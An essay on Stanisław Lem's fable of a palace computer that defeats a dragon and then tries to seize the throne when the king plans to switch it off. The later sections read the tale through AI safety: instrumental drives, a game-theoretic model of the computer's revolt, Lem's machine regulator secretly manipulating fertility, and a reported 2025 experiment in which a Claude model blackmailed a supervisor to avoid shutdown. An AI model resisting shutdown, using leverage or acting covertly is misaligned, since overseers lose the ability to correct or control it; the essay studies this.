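# Stanisław Lem's "Tale of the Computer That Fought a Dragon"

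## The tale and what happens in it

"Tale of the Computer That Fought a Dragon" is a short comic fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), who first published it in 1963. A warlike king puts a machine on the Moon to make armies for him. A garbled order makes it build a dragon, and the dragon demands the king's throne. An old computer in the palace cellar gets rid of the dragon by setting it sums, and then tries to take the throne itself.

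Lem trained as a doctor and is best known for the novel *Solaris* (1961). The SF Encyclopedia entry *Lem, Stanisław* describes the dozen years after 1956, when he published seventeen books, as his "golden noon". Two of the non-fiction books from those years deal with the same subjects as the fable. *Dialogi* (1957) applies cybernetics to society, and *Summa Technologiae* (1964) surveys what engineers might one day do with information, living things and whole societies.

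Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on or off. The king in the tale uses the word far more loosely, for thinking machines of every kind. A Polish school study guide from Ebookpoint similarly defines cybernetics as the science of building self-steering thinking machines.

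The fable belongs to *Bajki robotów* (*Fables for Robots*, 1964), a book of fairy tales about mechanical beings. According to Ebookpoint, Lem took the idea from the French writer Roger Caillois, who had called science fiction the modern fairy tale. Much of the comedy is in the vocabulary. Lem combines technical words with the language of old chronicles, producing "electroknights" and an official addressed as "his tinniness". Paweł Kozioł, writing for Culture.pl in 2011, calls this habit "anachronic contamination", a term he borrows from the critic Stanisław Barańczak. Kozioł also points out that the fables are vague about how any invention works, just as fairy tales are vague about magic. In this fable, Lem never explains how a machine could turn moon rock into a dragon.

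### Publication and translations

The literary weekly *Życie Literackie* printed the story in August 1963 as "Bajka o maszynie cyfrowej, co ze smokiem walczyła", literally "Fable of the digital machine that fought with a dragon". The book followed a year later. The tale first appeared in English in *Other Worlds, Other Seas*, Darko Suvin's anthology of science fiction from socialist countries, as James Wallace Harris recounts at Classics of Science Fiction. Its title there was "The Computer that Fought a Dragon", according to the bibliographic record at Author Wars, which lists a Random House hardcover from 1970 and a Berkley paperback from December 1972.

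The translation most English readers know is Michael Kandel's, in *Mortal Engines* (Seabury Press, 1977). Kandel combined eleven of the robot fables with other stories. CAVAL's library catalogue record for *Mortal Engines* lists the tale seventh among the book's fourteen pieces. David Hartwell reprinted the tale in *The World Treasury of Science Fiction* (1989), and Penguin Classics reissued *Mortal Engines* in 2016.

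### The king who had no enemies

The plot involves three machines, which short summaries tend to confuse. The king orders a lunar computer for the Moon, and it makes the electrodragon by mistake. The palace computer, which is the computer of the title, is older than the dragon and has no part in the mistake. It sits in the king's cellar and fights the dragon from there. Harris describes a king who "computerizes everything and then is threatened by an all-powerful computer", but this combines two separate threats, and no one in the story is all-powerful.

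The king in Pavel Weigel's Czech translation, *O počítači, který bojoval s drakem*, is Poleander Partobon, ruler of Kybera. He regards cybernetics as the highest of the military arts and has filled his planet with thinking machines. Stones in the road contain electronic brains that warn walkers not to trip. Trees, houses and pillars give directions, and brains hanging from the clouds announce rain. Mechanical spiders catch the cybernetic flies when they breed too fast. For every civilian device he owns two military ones, including a division of cybertanks and the warlike strategic computer in his palace.

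Nobody wants to invade Kybera, so the king has no chance to show his courage or prove that all his weapons are necessary. He orders his engineers to build artificial enemies and wins battles against them. His subjects suffer in the fighting, as the artificial enemies pour napalm on their homes and the king flattens whatever stands in his way during the chase. When they complain, the narrator calls them ungrateful, since it is all done to rescue them.

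The king eventually tires of war games at home and begins to dream of battles in space. Kybera has a large, empty Moon, and he raises heavy taxes to put an army there. His subjects pay willingly, hoping he will now test his weapons somewhere else. His engineers build the lunar computer, which is to produce the troops and arms in stages.

### One wrong letter

The king has heard that the lunar computer can do anything, so he starts testing it at once by telegraphing an order that has nothing to do with war. Kozioł explains that in Polish the order is for an *elektroskok*, an "electrojump". A transmission error changes a *k* to an *m*, turning the word into *elektrosmok*, an "electrodragon", and the rest of the plot follows from this. The lunar computer carries out the order it receives as well as it can, without malfunctioning or rebelling.

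No translator can keep that pun unchanged, because it depends on the Polish words for "jump" and "dragon". Weigel's king instead orders an *elektrodrama*, reasoning that a machine that can do everything can put on a play. The order reaches the Moon as *elektrodraka*, the form the Czech word for "electrodragon" takes as the object of a verb. Weigel's pun also depends on changing one letter, but from *m* to *k* rather than from *k* to *m*. Kozioł reads the episode as a version of the fairy-tale spell that backfires. The comparison fits closely, even in the detail that the words do harm whatever the speaker meant.

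The king, meanwhile, forgets that he sent any order. He is busy with another war, to free provinces that electroknights have seized. Then boulders begin to arrive from the Moon, and one hits the palace and smashes his collection of mechanical gnomes (Weigel calls them dwarfs "with feedback", a joke for readers of Wiener). Furious, he telegraphs the lunar computer to demand an explanation. He gets no answer, because the dragon has swallowed the computer and made it into its own tail.

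The king sends a punitive expedition led by his bravest computer, but it is destroyed in a flash and a bang. Unlike the enemies he had ordered from his engineers, the dragon fights in earnest. The king then sends cybernetic generals and colonels, and finally a "cyberissimo", which he watches through the telescope on his terrace as it lasts slightly longer. Meanwhile, the dragon eats the Moon and turns it into more dragon. The king and his subjects realize that it will attack their planet once the Moon is gone. He does not want to send more machines, because they lose, and he is too frightened to go himself.

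One night a message arrives on the telegraph in Poleander Partobon's bedroom, a gold instrument with a diamond stylus and a direct line to the Moon. He learns that he must give up his rule because the electrodragon intends to sit on his throne. Lem gives no motive beyond remarking that the dragon had the worst of intentions.

### Four proposals from the cellar

The king runs down to the cellar in ermine pyjamas and slippers. The palace computer there is old and very wise, but he has not yet asked it about the dragon because they quarrelled over a military operation before the dragon existed. He switches it on, waits for it to warm up, and begs for help.

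The palace computer first sets terms. The king must admit that it was right in the quarrel and appoint it, in Weigel's version, Grand Computing Hetman (a hetman was a military commander in old Poland and Bohemia). He may address it as "Your Ferromagneticity". The king agrees to everything.

The computer's first idea is to build a stronger dragon, which will break the bones of the one on the Moon. It starts without permission, and a huge electric claw is already growing out of its side when the king shouts at it to stop and asks how anyone would then remove the winner. The computer replies that an even stronger dragon would do it. The king says he does not want any dragon on the Moon at all. The computer considers this a different problem and scolds him for stating it so illogically.

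Next the computer recommends putting an antimoon carrying an antidragon into orbit around the Moon. Something rattles inside the computer, and the plan trails off into a nursery song about a little robot who is not afraid of water. The king finds a bad valve (one of the glass tubes that did the switching in early computers) and replaces it, but by then the computer has forgotten that it mentioned an antimoon. It then proposes a general theory of fighting electrodragons, of which the dragon on the Moon would be one easily solved special case. This is a fair parody of how a mathematician might like to proceed. The king declines because the theory requires some experimental electrodragons.

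The remaining proposal works. The palace computer calls it a variant of the method of successive approximations. The king is to telegraph the dragon and offer it the throne, on condition that it first carries out three quite simple mathematical operations. The dragon accepts. The line to the Moon is in the bedroom and the computer is in the cellar, so the king has to run up and down with each order and result, at one point so fast that his slippers fall off.

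### The three sums

The dragon's first task is to divide itself by itself. It does so, and nothing changes, because, as Lem puts it, there is only one electrodragon in one electrodragon. That remark fixes the arithmetic for all three orders. Count the dragon as 1, and they come out like this:

| Order | Sum | What is left on the Moon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divide yourself by yourself | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | One dragon |
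| Take your own square root | √1 = 1 | One dragon |
| Subtract yourself from yourself | 1 − 1 = 0 | Nothing |

When the king reports that the division has failed, the computer says it planned the failure as a distraction. The square root gives the dragon more trouble. The dragon creaks, pants and shakes until something inside it gives way and it has taken its own root, but it is exactly as large as before and still threatens the king. This time the computer offers no excuse and tells the king to calm down and order the subtraction.

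The dragon first subtracts its tail, which is whatever remained of the lunar computer, and then its legs and trunk. It notices that something is wrong and hesitates, but the operation continues. It subtracts its head, and zero is left. Ebookpoint's plot outline accurately calls this the monster's self-destruction, since nobody else harms it.

The joke is mathematically sound. Dividing the dragon by itself and taking its square root fail only because it counts as exactly 1. If it had counted as 9, the division would have reduced it to 1 and the square root to 3. Subtracting the dragon from itself would leave nothing whatever its size, so the palace computer could have begun with that. The procedure's grand name is misleading. In a real method of successive approximations, each round starts from the previous result and gets closer to the answer, whereas here the first two rounds achieve nothing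 and an unrelated operation removes the dragon. Lem leaves it open whether the computer had a plan or was simply trying things.

### Slippers

The delighted king runs down to the cellar. He thanks his "old computer", says it has worked hard and deserves a rest, and tells it he will switch it off at once.

The palace computer refuses. It complains that it has done what the king wanted, yet he now means to turn it off and has already stopped calling it Your Ferromagneticity. It says it will change itself into an electrodragon and drive him out of the kingdom. It expects to rule better than he did because he always consulted it on important matters, so it was really the ruler all along. This claim is somewhat exaggerated, since the king had left it switched off throughout the dragon's rise. The computer starts to change with much clanking, and flaming claws grow from its sides.

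The king is speechless. He pulls off his slippers, jumps at the machine and beats its valves with them. The blows scramble its program and cause the tale's second slip between two similar words. In Weigel's Czech, the computer was turning into an *elektrodrak*, a dragon, but becomes *elektrodrát*, electric wire, instead. It wheezes more and more quietly and collapses into an enormous tangle of shiny wire, which sparks until the current runs out. The king has stopped the palace computer by the same sort of accident that produced the dragon, an order corrupted on its way into a machine.

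He breathes out, puts his slippers back on and goes up to his bedroom. The experience has cured him of his taste for war, and for the rest of his life he concerns himself only with civil cybernetics. Lem mentions no change to the talking stones or the brains in the clouds, so presumably they remain.

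## The reading as satire on a warlike ruler

On the satirical reading, the tale is about King Poleander Partobon, his vanity and his wars, and the machines are the means he uses to do harm. He is a danger to his people long before anyone builds a computer on the Moon. He has that computer built only because he is bored with fighting artificial enemies at home. If he had been content with peace, there would have been no machine on the Moon to receive the garbled telegram.

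The wording supports this reading as much as the plot does. In Weigel's translation, Lem calls the king his subjects' protector in the same sentence in which the king destroys everything in his way. The subjects pay the Moon tax as protection money, hoping he will stop "liberating" them with his war machines. A few lines later he is liberating provinces from the electroknights, which he presumably also ordered, since nobody wants to invade Kybera. The narrator keeps to this official vocabulary throughout, and the joke depends on readers noticing, as the subjects have, how badly it matches events.

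The king may even be a machine himself. Mazur-Lejman (2017), in *Etyka robotów w Bajkach… Stanisława Lema*, a study of ethics in the Fables, classes the palace computer among machines owned by other machines, which would make the king a robot. Weigel's text neither states this nor rules it out. If she is right, the satirical reading is much stronger, because the fight in the cellar is between a master and a servant of the same kind rather than between mankind and its inventions. She groups the cycle's megalomaniac rulers with the robots whose technical powers have grown while their minds and morals have not.

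Poleander resembles many other rulers in Lem's work. In *Science fiction a polityka*, the Polish critic Jarzębski (1983) describes the kings of *The Cyberiad* (1965), the cycle that grew out of the Fables, as spending their time gratifying whims and holding on to power. They crave new amusements, and they spy on and rob their subjects because they cannot otherwise master either rebellion or their own fear and boredom. Jarzębski concludes that this kind of power looks useless to society and mainly serves itself. He also notes that Lem usually sets against such a king a constructor who answers his whims with competent, reasoned work. Kybera has no such figure. Its unnamed engineers build whatever the king orders, and nobody bargains with him until the palace computer does.

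### Ever stronger dragons

The palace computer's first plan works like an arms race, in which each new weapon becomes the reason for the next. Each dragon would need a stronger one to remove it.

The king wants no dragons on the Moon, but to get rid of the one already there he needs a stronger one. The second dragon kills the first and stays, so he needs a third to get rid of the second, and so on. Each round adds one dragon and removes one, so there is always one left, and it is stronger than the one before. A natural limit on how strong a dragon can be would not make the plan work, because the series would end with the strongest possible dragon on the Moon and nothing available to beat it.

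The computer does not see the difficulty because it understands its task as defeating the current dragon, and each round achieves that. Mazur-Lejman observes that the computer takes everything literally and ignores consequences, so the king has to watch over its choices and word his wishes exactly. This counts against a purely political reading, since it puts part of the danger in the machine. Even so, she holds the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, and here the operator is the king.

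Although the story satirizes the king as a fool, he is the one who spots the flaw, because he knows it from experience. He has just tried escalation himself and lost every machine he sent to the Moon. His policy at home was circular in the same way, since each victory over an artificial enemy left him needing another.

The computer's next two ideas also begin with more dragons. The general theory of fighting electrodragons requires experimental ones, so even research into defence adds to the danger. The other idea is an antidragon, but the computer breaks into its nursery song before it can explain. If "anti" means what it does in physics, where matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact, dragon and antidragon would both vanish, and this would be the only one of the three schemes that could end the series of dragons.

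Lem used an endless series again in "Kobyszczę", a later story that Jarzębski discusses. The inventor Trurl cannot work out how to make thinking beings happy, so he builds a computer to solve the problem. It builds a larger computer and passes it the unsolved problem, and each new computer does the same. Jarzębski takes this partly as a joke about scholars who avoid hard questions. The dragon series is worse because each dragon solves the problem it was built for and then becomes a bigger one.

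The comparison with a real arms race is loose in one respect. A real one has two sides, each afraid of falling behind, but Kybera has no rival and supplies both the threat and the remedy itself. A closer parallel is Lem's novel *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, set inside a gigantic, sealed-off future Pentagon. Jarzębski finds in it a militarised society that cuts itself off from the outside world and invents an imaginary enemy, convincing enough to keep every citizen under arms. Poleander goes further by ordering real enemies, which drop napalm.

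### Writing under the censor

The tale appeared in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The SF Encyclopedia places Lem's parables in an age of "rival political absolutisms", and a story about weapons that make stronger weapons necessary suits that age. But the connection is circumstantial, because Lem mentions neither power and gives Poleander no foreign opponent.

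Lem had practical reasons to be indirect. Communist Poland had a state censorship office from 1946 until 1990. Mazurkiewicz, discussing the science fiction of the 1980s in *Nowe odsłony fantastyki zaangażowanej*, writes that because of this office, authors could criticise social and political conditions only under licence. The same office was operating in 1963. *Nie być Indiotą*, a study of Lem's *Star Diaries*, mentions that writers including Lem used anti-imperialism as a device to get around the censor. A censor could have taken the napalm in the tale, a weapon American forces had used in Korea, as a reference to the West.

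Lem also used disguise. According to Lem.pl's page on *Tale of the Three Storytelling Machines of King Genius*, one story in *The Cyberiad* features Karl Marx under the name Malapusticus Pandemonius, and his utopian schemes end in "chaos and carnage". The Modern Language Association claims more generally, in its Apple Books description of the 2026 selection *The Playful Lem*, that Lem's oblique attacks on aggression and totalitarianism helped him avoid censorship. This is a publisher's blurb about a whole volume, so it is weak evidence for any single story.

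According to Jarzębski, Lem moved from early attacks on American imperialists to models and allegories whose real-world targets are hard to pin down. In the mid-1950s he published Ijon Tichy's twenty-fourth voyage, about a people who submit to a machine's idea of perfect order and perish. The stories around it encouraged readers to take it as anti-Western, but Jarzębski suggests that later readers would sooner take it as a reckoning with Stalinism. Poleander could pass in print in the same way, because he is a fairy-tale monarch with no party and no recognisable country, and a Polish weekly did print his story.

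### What the critics were discussing

Most critics who found tyranny in the Fables were writing about the book as a whole. Paweł Kozioł collects several of their judgements at Culture.pl. The poet Stanisław Grochowiak, reviewing the book in 1965, found that mankind's old troubles had survived in the robots' technological paradise, among them "tyrannies, crimes, superstitions and nonsense". Jan Gondowicz recalled that when he read the Fables at fourteen, communist Poland ceased to exist for him. He thought they "ignored reality more fully than any other literary phenomenon of the time", but he also pointed out their allusions to totalitarian authorities.

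Stanisław Barańczak likened the Fables to the mock-heroic, the genre that parodies poems about gods and heroes, and the comparison suits this tale particularly well. Poleander is the great warrior of Kybera, yet he defeats only one opponent in person, an old computer in his cellar, using a pair of slippers.

James Wallace Harris is one of the few to write about this tale on its own. In a 2023 post at Classics of Science Fiction, he calls it "obviously a satire", aimed both at computerizing everything and at leaders who exert power to inflate their egos. He suggests that the childlike form may have made it politically safer to write, although he places Lem in the USSR until a commenter corrects him. He also tries replacing "king" with "Putin" and finds that it "kind of works". It does, as would many other names, because the satire applies to a type of ruler. This makes it durable, but it also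 means that readers can't infer from it whom Lem had in mind in 1963.

The tale is a mild attack on tyranny by the standards of its own book. According to Culture.pl's essay on "Uranowe uszy" ("Uranium Ears"), bad rulers in the Fables are generally humiliated, punished or destroyed, and an upright hero from among the oppressed takes the highest office. Poleander suffers some humiliation but keeps his throne, and his subjects gain only quieter surroundings.

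### The king's wish and the garbled telegram

*Fantastyka naukowa jako bajka* (Gall 2022) makes the most developed argument that the tale is about more than machines. Gall begins with the robots' universe, where everything is a machine and engineers can make almost anything, so nature no longer limits what a person may try to do. No agreed scale of values limits it either. Gall uses the philosopher Max Horkheimer's term "subjective reason" for the thinking that remains, which finds efficient means to an end and assumes that the end is sensible. Once everything is feasible, the important question is what is worth wanting. Gall concludes that future catastrophes may come from the desires technology serves, and not necessarily from technology itself.

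His evidence comes from four other fables in which the pursuit of a wish brings on disaster. In "Uranium Ears" a tyrant makes his subjects wear uranium armour, so that any crowd large enough to plot against him will explode. An engineer gives them uranium coins to pay their taxes with, and the pile in the treasury blows up the palace and the tyrant. King Murdas, afraid of being overthrown, enlarges his own body until it takes in the whole city, and then falls apart from within. Three electroknights die on a freezing planet seeking jewels of frozen gas, which would be worthless anywhere warmer. In "White Death" a people builds its cities inside a planet for safety, and mould from a crashed spaceship spreads through them.

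Gall does not discuss Poleander, but much of his argument can be extended to him. The king wants a real enemy, and the dragon is his first opponent that fights in earnest. It comes from the machine he built to supply him with wars. His engineers and computers work out how to achieve his goals but leave the choice of goals to him. The argument fits Poleander less well in one respect, because the tyrant is killed by his own uranium law, whereas Poleander's wish leads to the dragon only through a slip on the telegraph line.

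The garbled telegram is the main difficulty for the satirical reading as a whole, because the accident seems to excuse the king. Lem could have written a political allegory with a plainer moral by having the king order the dragon deliberately, as he had ordered all his other enemies.

The obvious reply is that the accident does so much harm only because of how Poleander rules. He sends the order on a whim, and nobody has to approve it. A clerk who had to confirm the order would have questioned the misprint, but in Kybera the order is carried out as written.

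Lem's other writing strengthens this reply. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, explains that *Dialogi* treats society as a system of elements with information flowing between them, and that a barrier to this flow, "intentional or not", causes serious disturbances. Lem's point was political. The book contributed to the Polish debate after 1956 about the defects of socialist society, and Jarzębski's later essay adds that it criticised the socialist state for excessive centralism. Kybera is an extreme case of that fault. Every order starts with the king, and when his subjects complain about the results, he treats their complaints as ingratitude. In Weigel's version, the only things in the kingdom that Lem describes as having feedback are the king's mechanical gnomes, which are smashed by a boulder from the Moon.

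Lem's theory of the fairy tale offers another explanation. In a 1970 treatise, which Gall quotes, Lem argued that real accidents cannot happen in a classic fairy tale. Aladdin's lamp never breaks down, and no knight gets eaten by a dragon because he slipped on a banana skin. Gall explains that science fiction, by contrast, allows chance. By that standard, the misread letter is a real accident, and Poleander lives in a world where good intentions, or merely idle ones, do not protect anybody.

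These replies show why a small error becomes a catastrophe under such a king. But his vanity does not explain why the lunar computer built a dragon without questioning the order. An officer on the Moon might have telegraphed back to ask whether the king really wanted one.

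## The reading as a parable of control and leverage

The control reading starts from the fact that the lunar computer never sends that telegram. It treats the tale as being about machines that escape their makers' control or gain control over them. Control fails four times in the story, each time for a different reason, so fixing one failure would not fix the others. One machine obeys a corrupted order, another solves the wrong problem, the dragon grows until it can make demands, and an adviser concludes that it has been governing all along.

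The reading has no established author. Writers on AI have drawn on other works by Lem. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, use *The Cyberiad* to consider what societies run by AI might look like, and avturchin (2016), in *AI safety in the age of neural networks*, cites a prediction Lem made in 1959. *Artificial Instinct* (2021) complains that scholars of AI ethics quote Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as if they were genuine proposals, while Lem remains undervalued. But this fable seems to have played no part in the debate about AI safety, so the case for the control reading has to come from the text.

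Mazur-Lejman makes the closest published argument. She observes that the palace computer takes instructions literally and will not correct a person's mistake. She argues that machines may turn on their makers without ever acquiring free will, and that the cause may even be their inability to think for themselves.

### Orders and what they leave out

The king's order is garbled on its way to the Moon, so he could not have prevented the disaster by choosing his words better. The usual safeguard against such errors is to have the receiver repeat the message before acting on it, but this might not have worked because the king had already forgotten the order. The lunar computer also had little reason to doubt the message. The king had spent years ordering artificial enemies and might well have wanted a dragon, so a machine that guessed his wishes from his past orders could have built one too.

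The palace computer hears its instructions correctly and still goes wrong. In Weigel's version, the king makes two requests at once, to save him and to tell him how to beat the dragon. The computer works on the second, which a stronger dragon would satisfy, and then complains that the king never said he wanted no dragon at all.

The complaint is partly fair, because the king had not said so, but he could hardly have listed in advance everything he did not want. People often discover a condition only when they see a plan that breaks it, and the king discovers his when a claw starts growing out of the machine. Having the computer repeat the order would not have helped, since it would have said "beat the dragon" and he would have agreed. He is saved because he sees the work before it is finished, though only just in time.

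Even the king's corrected wish has a gap. He says he wants no dragons *there*, on the Moon, and the computer later starts turning itself into one in his cellar. Lem may not have planned this, but it is what one would expect from a machine that takes instructions so literally.

### The dragon grows first and threatens later

Leverage is the power you have over someone when you can harm them or withhold help they need. The dragon's leverage is its ability to harm. The dragon makes no demands while it is small. By the time it asks for the throne, it has absorbed the machine that was to supply the king's armies, and he has none left that he is willing to risk. He had plenty of warning that something was wrong, beginning with the boulders, but he did not learn what the dragon wanted until he had almost no way to refuse.

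Writers on AI safety have a general explanation for this order of events. Some goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, are instrumental, meaning they are wanted because they help with many other aims. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to develop "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, among others. By "drives" he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A system pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off, and more of it if it has more material and energy, so his argument does not require a machine to fear death or enjoy power.

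Bostrom (2012) turns this into two theses in *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful to all of them. One can therefore predict some of what such an agent will do without knowing its final goal.

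The dragon's diet fits this description well. Lem never explains what the dragon would do with a kingdom, but adding the Moon's bulk to its body would help with almost any plan. The dragon is a poor example in another respect, because Lem gives it the worst of intentions towards the king and his realm, whereas Omohundro warns about systems whose goals are harmless. A reader who took the dragon as the model of a dangerous machine would look for malice and miss the case that worries Omohundro.

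The palace computer fits better. It threatens the throne only after the king says he will switch it off, and a machine that wants to go on doing anything has a reason to resist that. But this explanation is also incomplete. The computer was off when the king came down to the cellar, and Lem mentions no earlier revolt. It also asks for a grand title before anyone has threatened it, which looks more like vanity than strategy. By the end it has a rank to lose, and the way the king addresses it offends it as much as his threat to switch it off.

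### A bargain that expires

The palace computer has leverage because the king cannot do without its help, so he accepts its terms before hearing any advice. But he needs that help to save his throne only until the dragon subtracts its head. The dragon's leverage is more durable, because its threat grows with every piece of the Moon it eats, and it could threaten the king again the day after he gave in. The computer also bargains badly, obtaining an office and a form of address without asking the king to leave it switched on. Once it has no help left to withhold, it turns to threat, as the dragon did, and starts to become a dragon itself.

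A small game shows why the bargain fails, using illustrative numbers that are not in Lem's story. Suppose the king values his throne at 100 and loses 1 by honouring the computer's title, which includes leaving the computer on to enjoy it. While the dragon threatens him, he will promise anything that would lose him less than 100, because keeping both the throne and this promise leaves him with 99, and refusing leaves him with nothing. Once the dragon has gone, he has the throne either way, so even though his promise was sincere enough when he made it, he now gets 100 by breaking it and only 99 by keeping it.

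Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side commits money or work that it cannot take back, and the other side then uses this to get better terms or avoid paying. A supplier who builds a factory to make parts for a single customer runs the same risk, because the customer can insist on a lower price once the factory is built. The usual protections are a contract that a court will enforce, payment in advance, or holding something back until the other side pays. No court on Kybera can bind the king, and the computer holds nothing back.

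The computer can still revolt, and the king ought to take this into account. Suppose that being on and honoured is worth 10 to it, the throne 100, and being switched off or wrecked 0. If the king breaks his word, it has nothing to lose by revolting. What each side should do then depends on how likely a revolt is to succeed:

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | King keeps his word / breaks it | Honoured computer stays loyal / revolts | Result |
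| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 99 / 99.5 | 10 / 0.5 | The king breaks his word and the computer revolts |
| 5% | 99 / 95 | 10 / 5 | The bargain holds |
| 20% | about 80 / 80 | 10 / 20 | The computer revolts even if the king keeps his word |

With these numbers, the bargain holds when the chance is between 1% and 10%. The king has no reason to bother about a weaker computer, and a title would not satisfy a stronger one. Good treatment is therefore a safeguard only against a machine of middling power, and the king must offer more as the machine gets stronger.

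Even the middle row depends on the king giving notice. If he can switch the computer off without warning, he keeps the full 100, so he should. A computer that foresees this expects to gain nothing by waiting, so it does better to act first, however slim its chances. Poleander gets the worst of both arrangements because he intends to break the bargain and tells the computer so while it is still running. Mazur-Lejman mentions a 2017 proposal in the European Parliament to make manufacturers fit robots with "kill switches". Poleander already has one, but it fails because he announces his plan before using it.

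### Who had been ruling?

The palace computer claims to have been the real ruler because the king consulted it so often. But the king still rules, since he can refuse its advice, and he rejects two of its proposals even on the night of the dragon.

The king could reject the stronger dragon because he understood what was wrong with it. But when the computer turns to arithmetic, he has no idea why the dragon should take its own square root, and he runs up and down the stairs delivering whatever telegram the computer gives him. For those few minutes, the computer makes the decisions. The more often a ruler can judge an adviser's proposals, the less the adviser governs, whether or not the ruler habitually asks for its opinion.

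Lem took up the same difficulty seriously a year after the tale appeared, in *Summa Technologiae*, where he discussed "electrocracy", his word for government by machine. He began with the "black box", a device that turns inputs into outputs by a process that nobody understands, including its designer. The cyberneticist Stafford Beer had proposed a steel mill with a brain of this sort, which would adjust to changing prices, supplies and wages much as an organism adjusts to its surroundings. Beer left the highest decisions to a board of owners. Lem thought this protected the owners' authority only in appearance, because a brain that keeps the mill efficient will in practice decide whom to lay off and perhaps which competitors to ruin.

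One remedy would be to put a higher black box in charge of the others and program it to enforce labour law and fair dealing. Lem imagines such a regulator noticing that the population is growing too fast for living standards to last. It learns of a chemical that is harmless to health but lowers fertility, and decides to add it to the drinking water in secret, since people who knew would drink from wells. He calls rule by such hidden measures "cryptocracy". To prevent it, he requires the regulator to publish its plans and adds a human advisory body with a "safety brake", which the advisers use to stop the scheme.

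The regulator then tries less direct methods. It finds that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, so it encourages the medicine's use and tells the advisers about the connection. They test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the mutation it causes affects fertility only in combination with another, caused by a remedy for baldness that the animals have not taken. Nobody has lied, and Lem insists that the regulator is no "electronic Satan". It knows nothing about genes and has merely used a correlation.

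Poleander is in the position of those advisers. He stops the computer when he can see a claw, and it thinks of something else. Eventually it proposes a plan that he cannot assess, and he approves it. The sums turn out to be what he needed, but he would have approved them just as readily if they had contained a hidden drawback.

The palace computer is easier to deal with than the regulator because it announces that it wants the throne, which gives the king a chance to take off his slippers. He can also open it, find a bad valve and replace it, so it is not a black box. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, because he expected machine intelligence to evolve rather than follow a designer's plan. Nobody could repair such a system by finding and replacing one faulty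 part.

Lem wants scientists to use black boxes to study questions too complex for people alone, provided that the decision stays "in human hands". He also sees that this may not be enough, and remarks that it is highly unclear whose interests the advisory body would represent. On Kybera, King Poleander makes the decisions that Lem reserves for humans.

### Wiener's magicians

Wiener had already connected cybernetics with fairy tales, and Lem knew his work. He came across it in a Kraków seminar for young researchers run by the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski, which Lem attended in 1948–1950 according to Ziemian's *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema* (2025). Lem's English was poor. In an interview quoted in Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), he recalls reading *Cybernetics* slowly with a dictionary, almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs. According to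 Gall, he later summarised the book for the journal *Życie Nauki*. Cybernetics was unfashionable in Poland at the time. Majewski relates that a philosophical dictionary still described it as a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1955, and that Lem tried to smuggle it into a novel for teenagers under the name "mechaneuristics".

Wiener added a chapter on learning machines to the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961. Gall quotes a passage in which Wiener says that the idea of powerful non-human devices able to carry through a policy, and of their dangers, is old, and that only the working devices are new. Earlier ages imagined the same powers as magic, and their folk tales "have thoroughly explored the moral situation of the magician". Lem had evidently come across this chapter by 1964, since *Summa Technologiae* mentions one in the new edition on the unpredictable results of such machines. It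 is uncertain whether he knew it when he wrote the tale, and he hardly needed it to think of putting a computer in a fairy tale.

Wiener's comparison suits some parts of the story better than others. His favourite example was "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The lunar computer resembles the broom, as does the dragon, which notices that the subtraction is going badly but cannot break it off. Mazur-Lejman recalls the legend of the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi in Prague brought to life with a written word. In one version, the golem begins to murder the people it was meant to protect, and the rabbi has to remove the word. The king accidentally does something similar to the palace computer with footwear.

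Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, points out that "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" takes the designer's point of view and leaves out the operator or user. He adds that each generation since the 1940s has rediscovered Wiener's problem and proposed much the same remedy, which is for engineers to find better ways to specify what machines should do. Poleander is a user. He has designed nothing, and his only powers over his machines are asking, refusing and switching them off. Better specification might have spared him the dragon, but it would not have prevented the quarrel over the switch, which breaks out after the computer has given him exactly what he wanted.

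The closest folk tale to that part of the story is "The Pied Piper of Hamelin". A town overrun by rats promises a piper a fee to get rid of them. Once the rats are gone, the town refuses to pay, and he leads away its children. The townspeople had made clear what they wanted, and the piper had understood them.

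## Where the readings part, and what tests of AI systems show

The piper's motive is easy to understand, since the town owes him money. The palace computer's motive is less clear, and the two readings explain it differently. On the satirical reading, it has spent its working life advising a warlord and now wants what he has. On the control reading, it wants to stay switched on, and taking the throne would ensure that.

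### Where the wish to rule comes from

Lem's text does not settle which reading is right. The computer revolts after the king threatens to switch it off, which favours the control reading, but its speech fits that reading less well. A machine that only wanted to stay on could offer to leave the king alone if he agreed not to switch it off. The palace computer instead announces that it will drive him out.

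Real AI models have proposed that sort of deal, in the form of blackmail. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the best-known case, from an experiment that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

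Some of the models' written reasoning follows Omohundro's argument closely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case in which the model's goal was to serve American interests. Without mentioning fear of death, the model reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability" and decided on blackmail.

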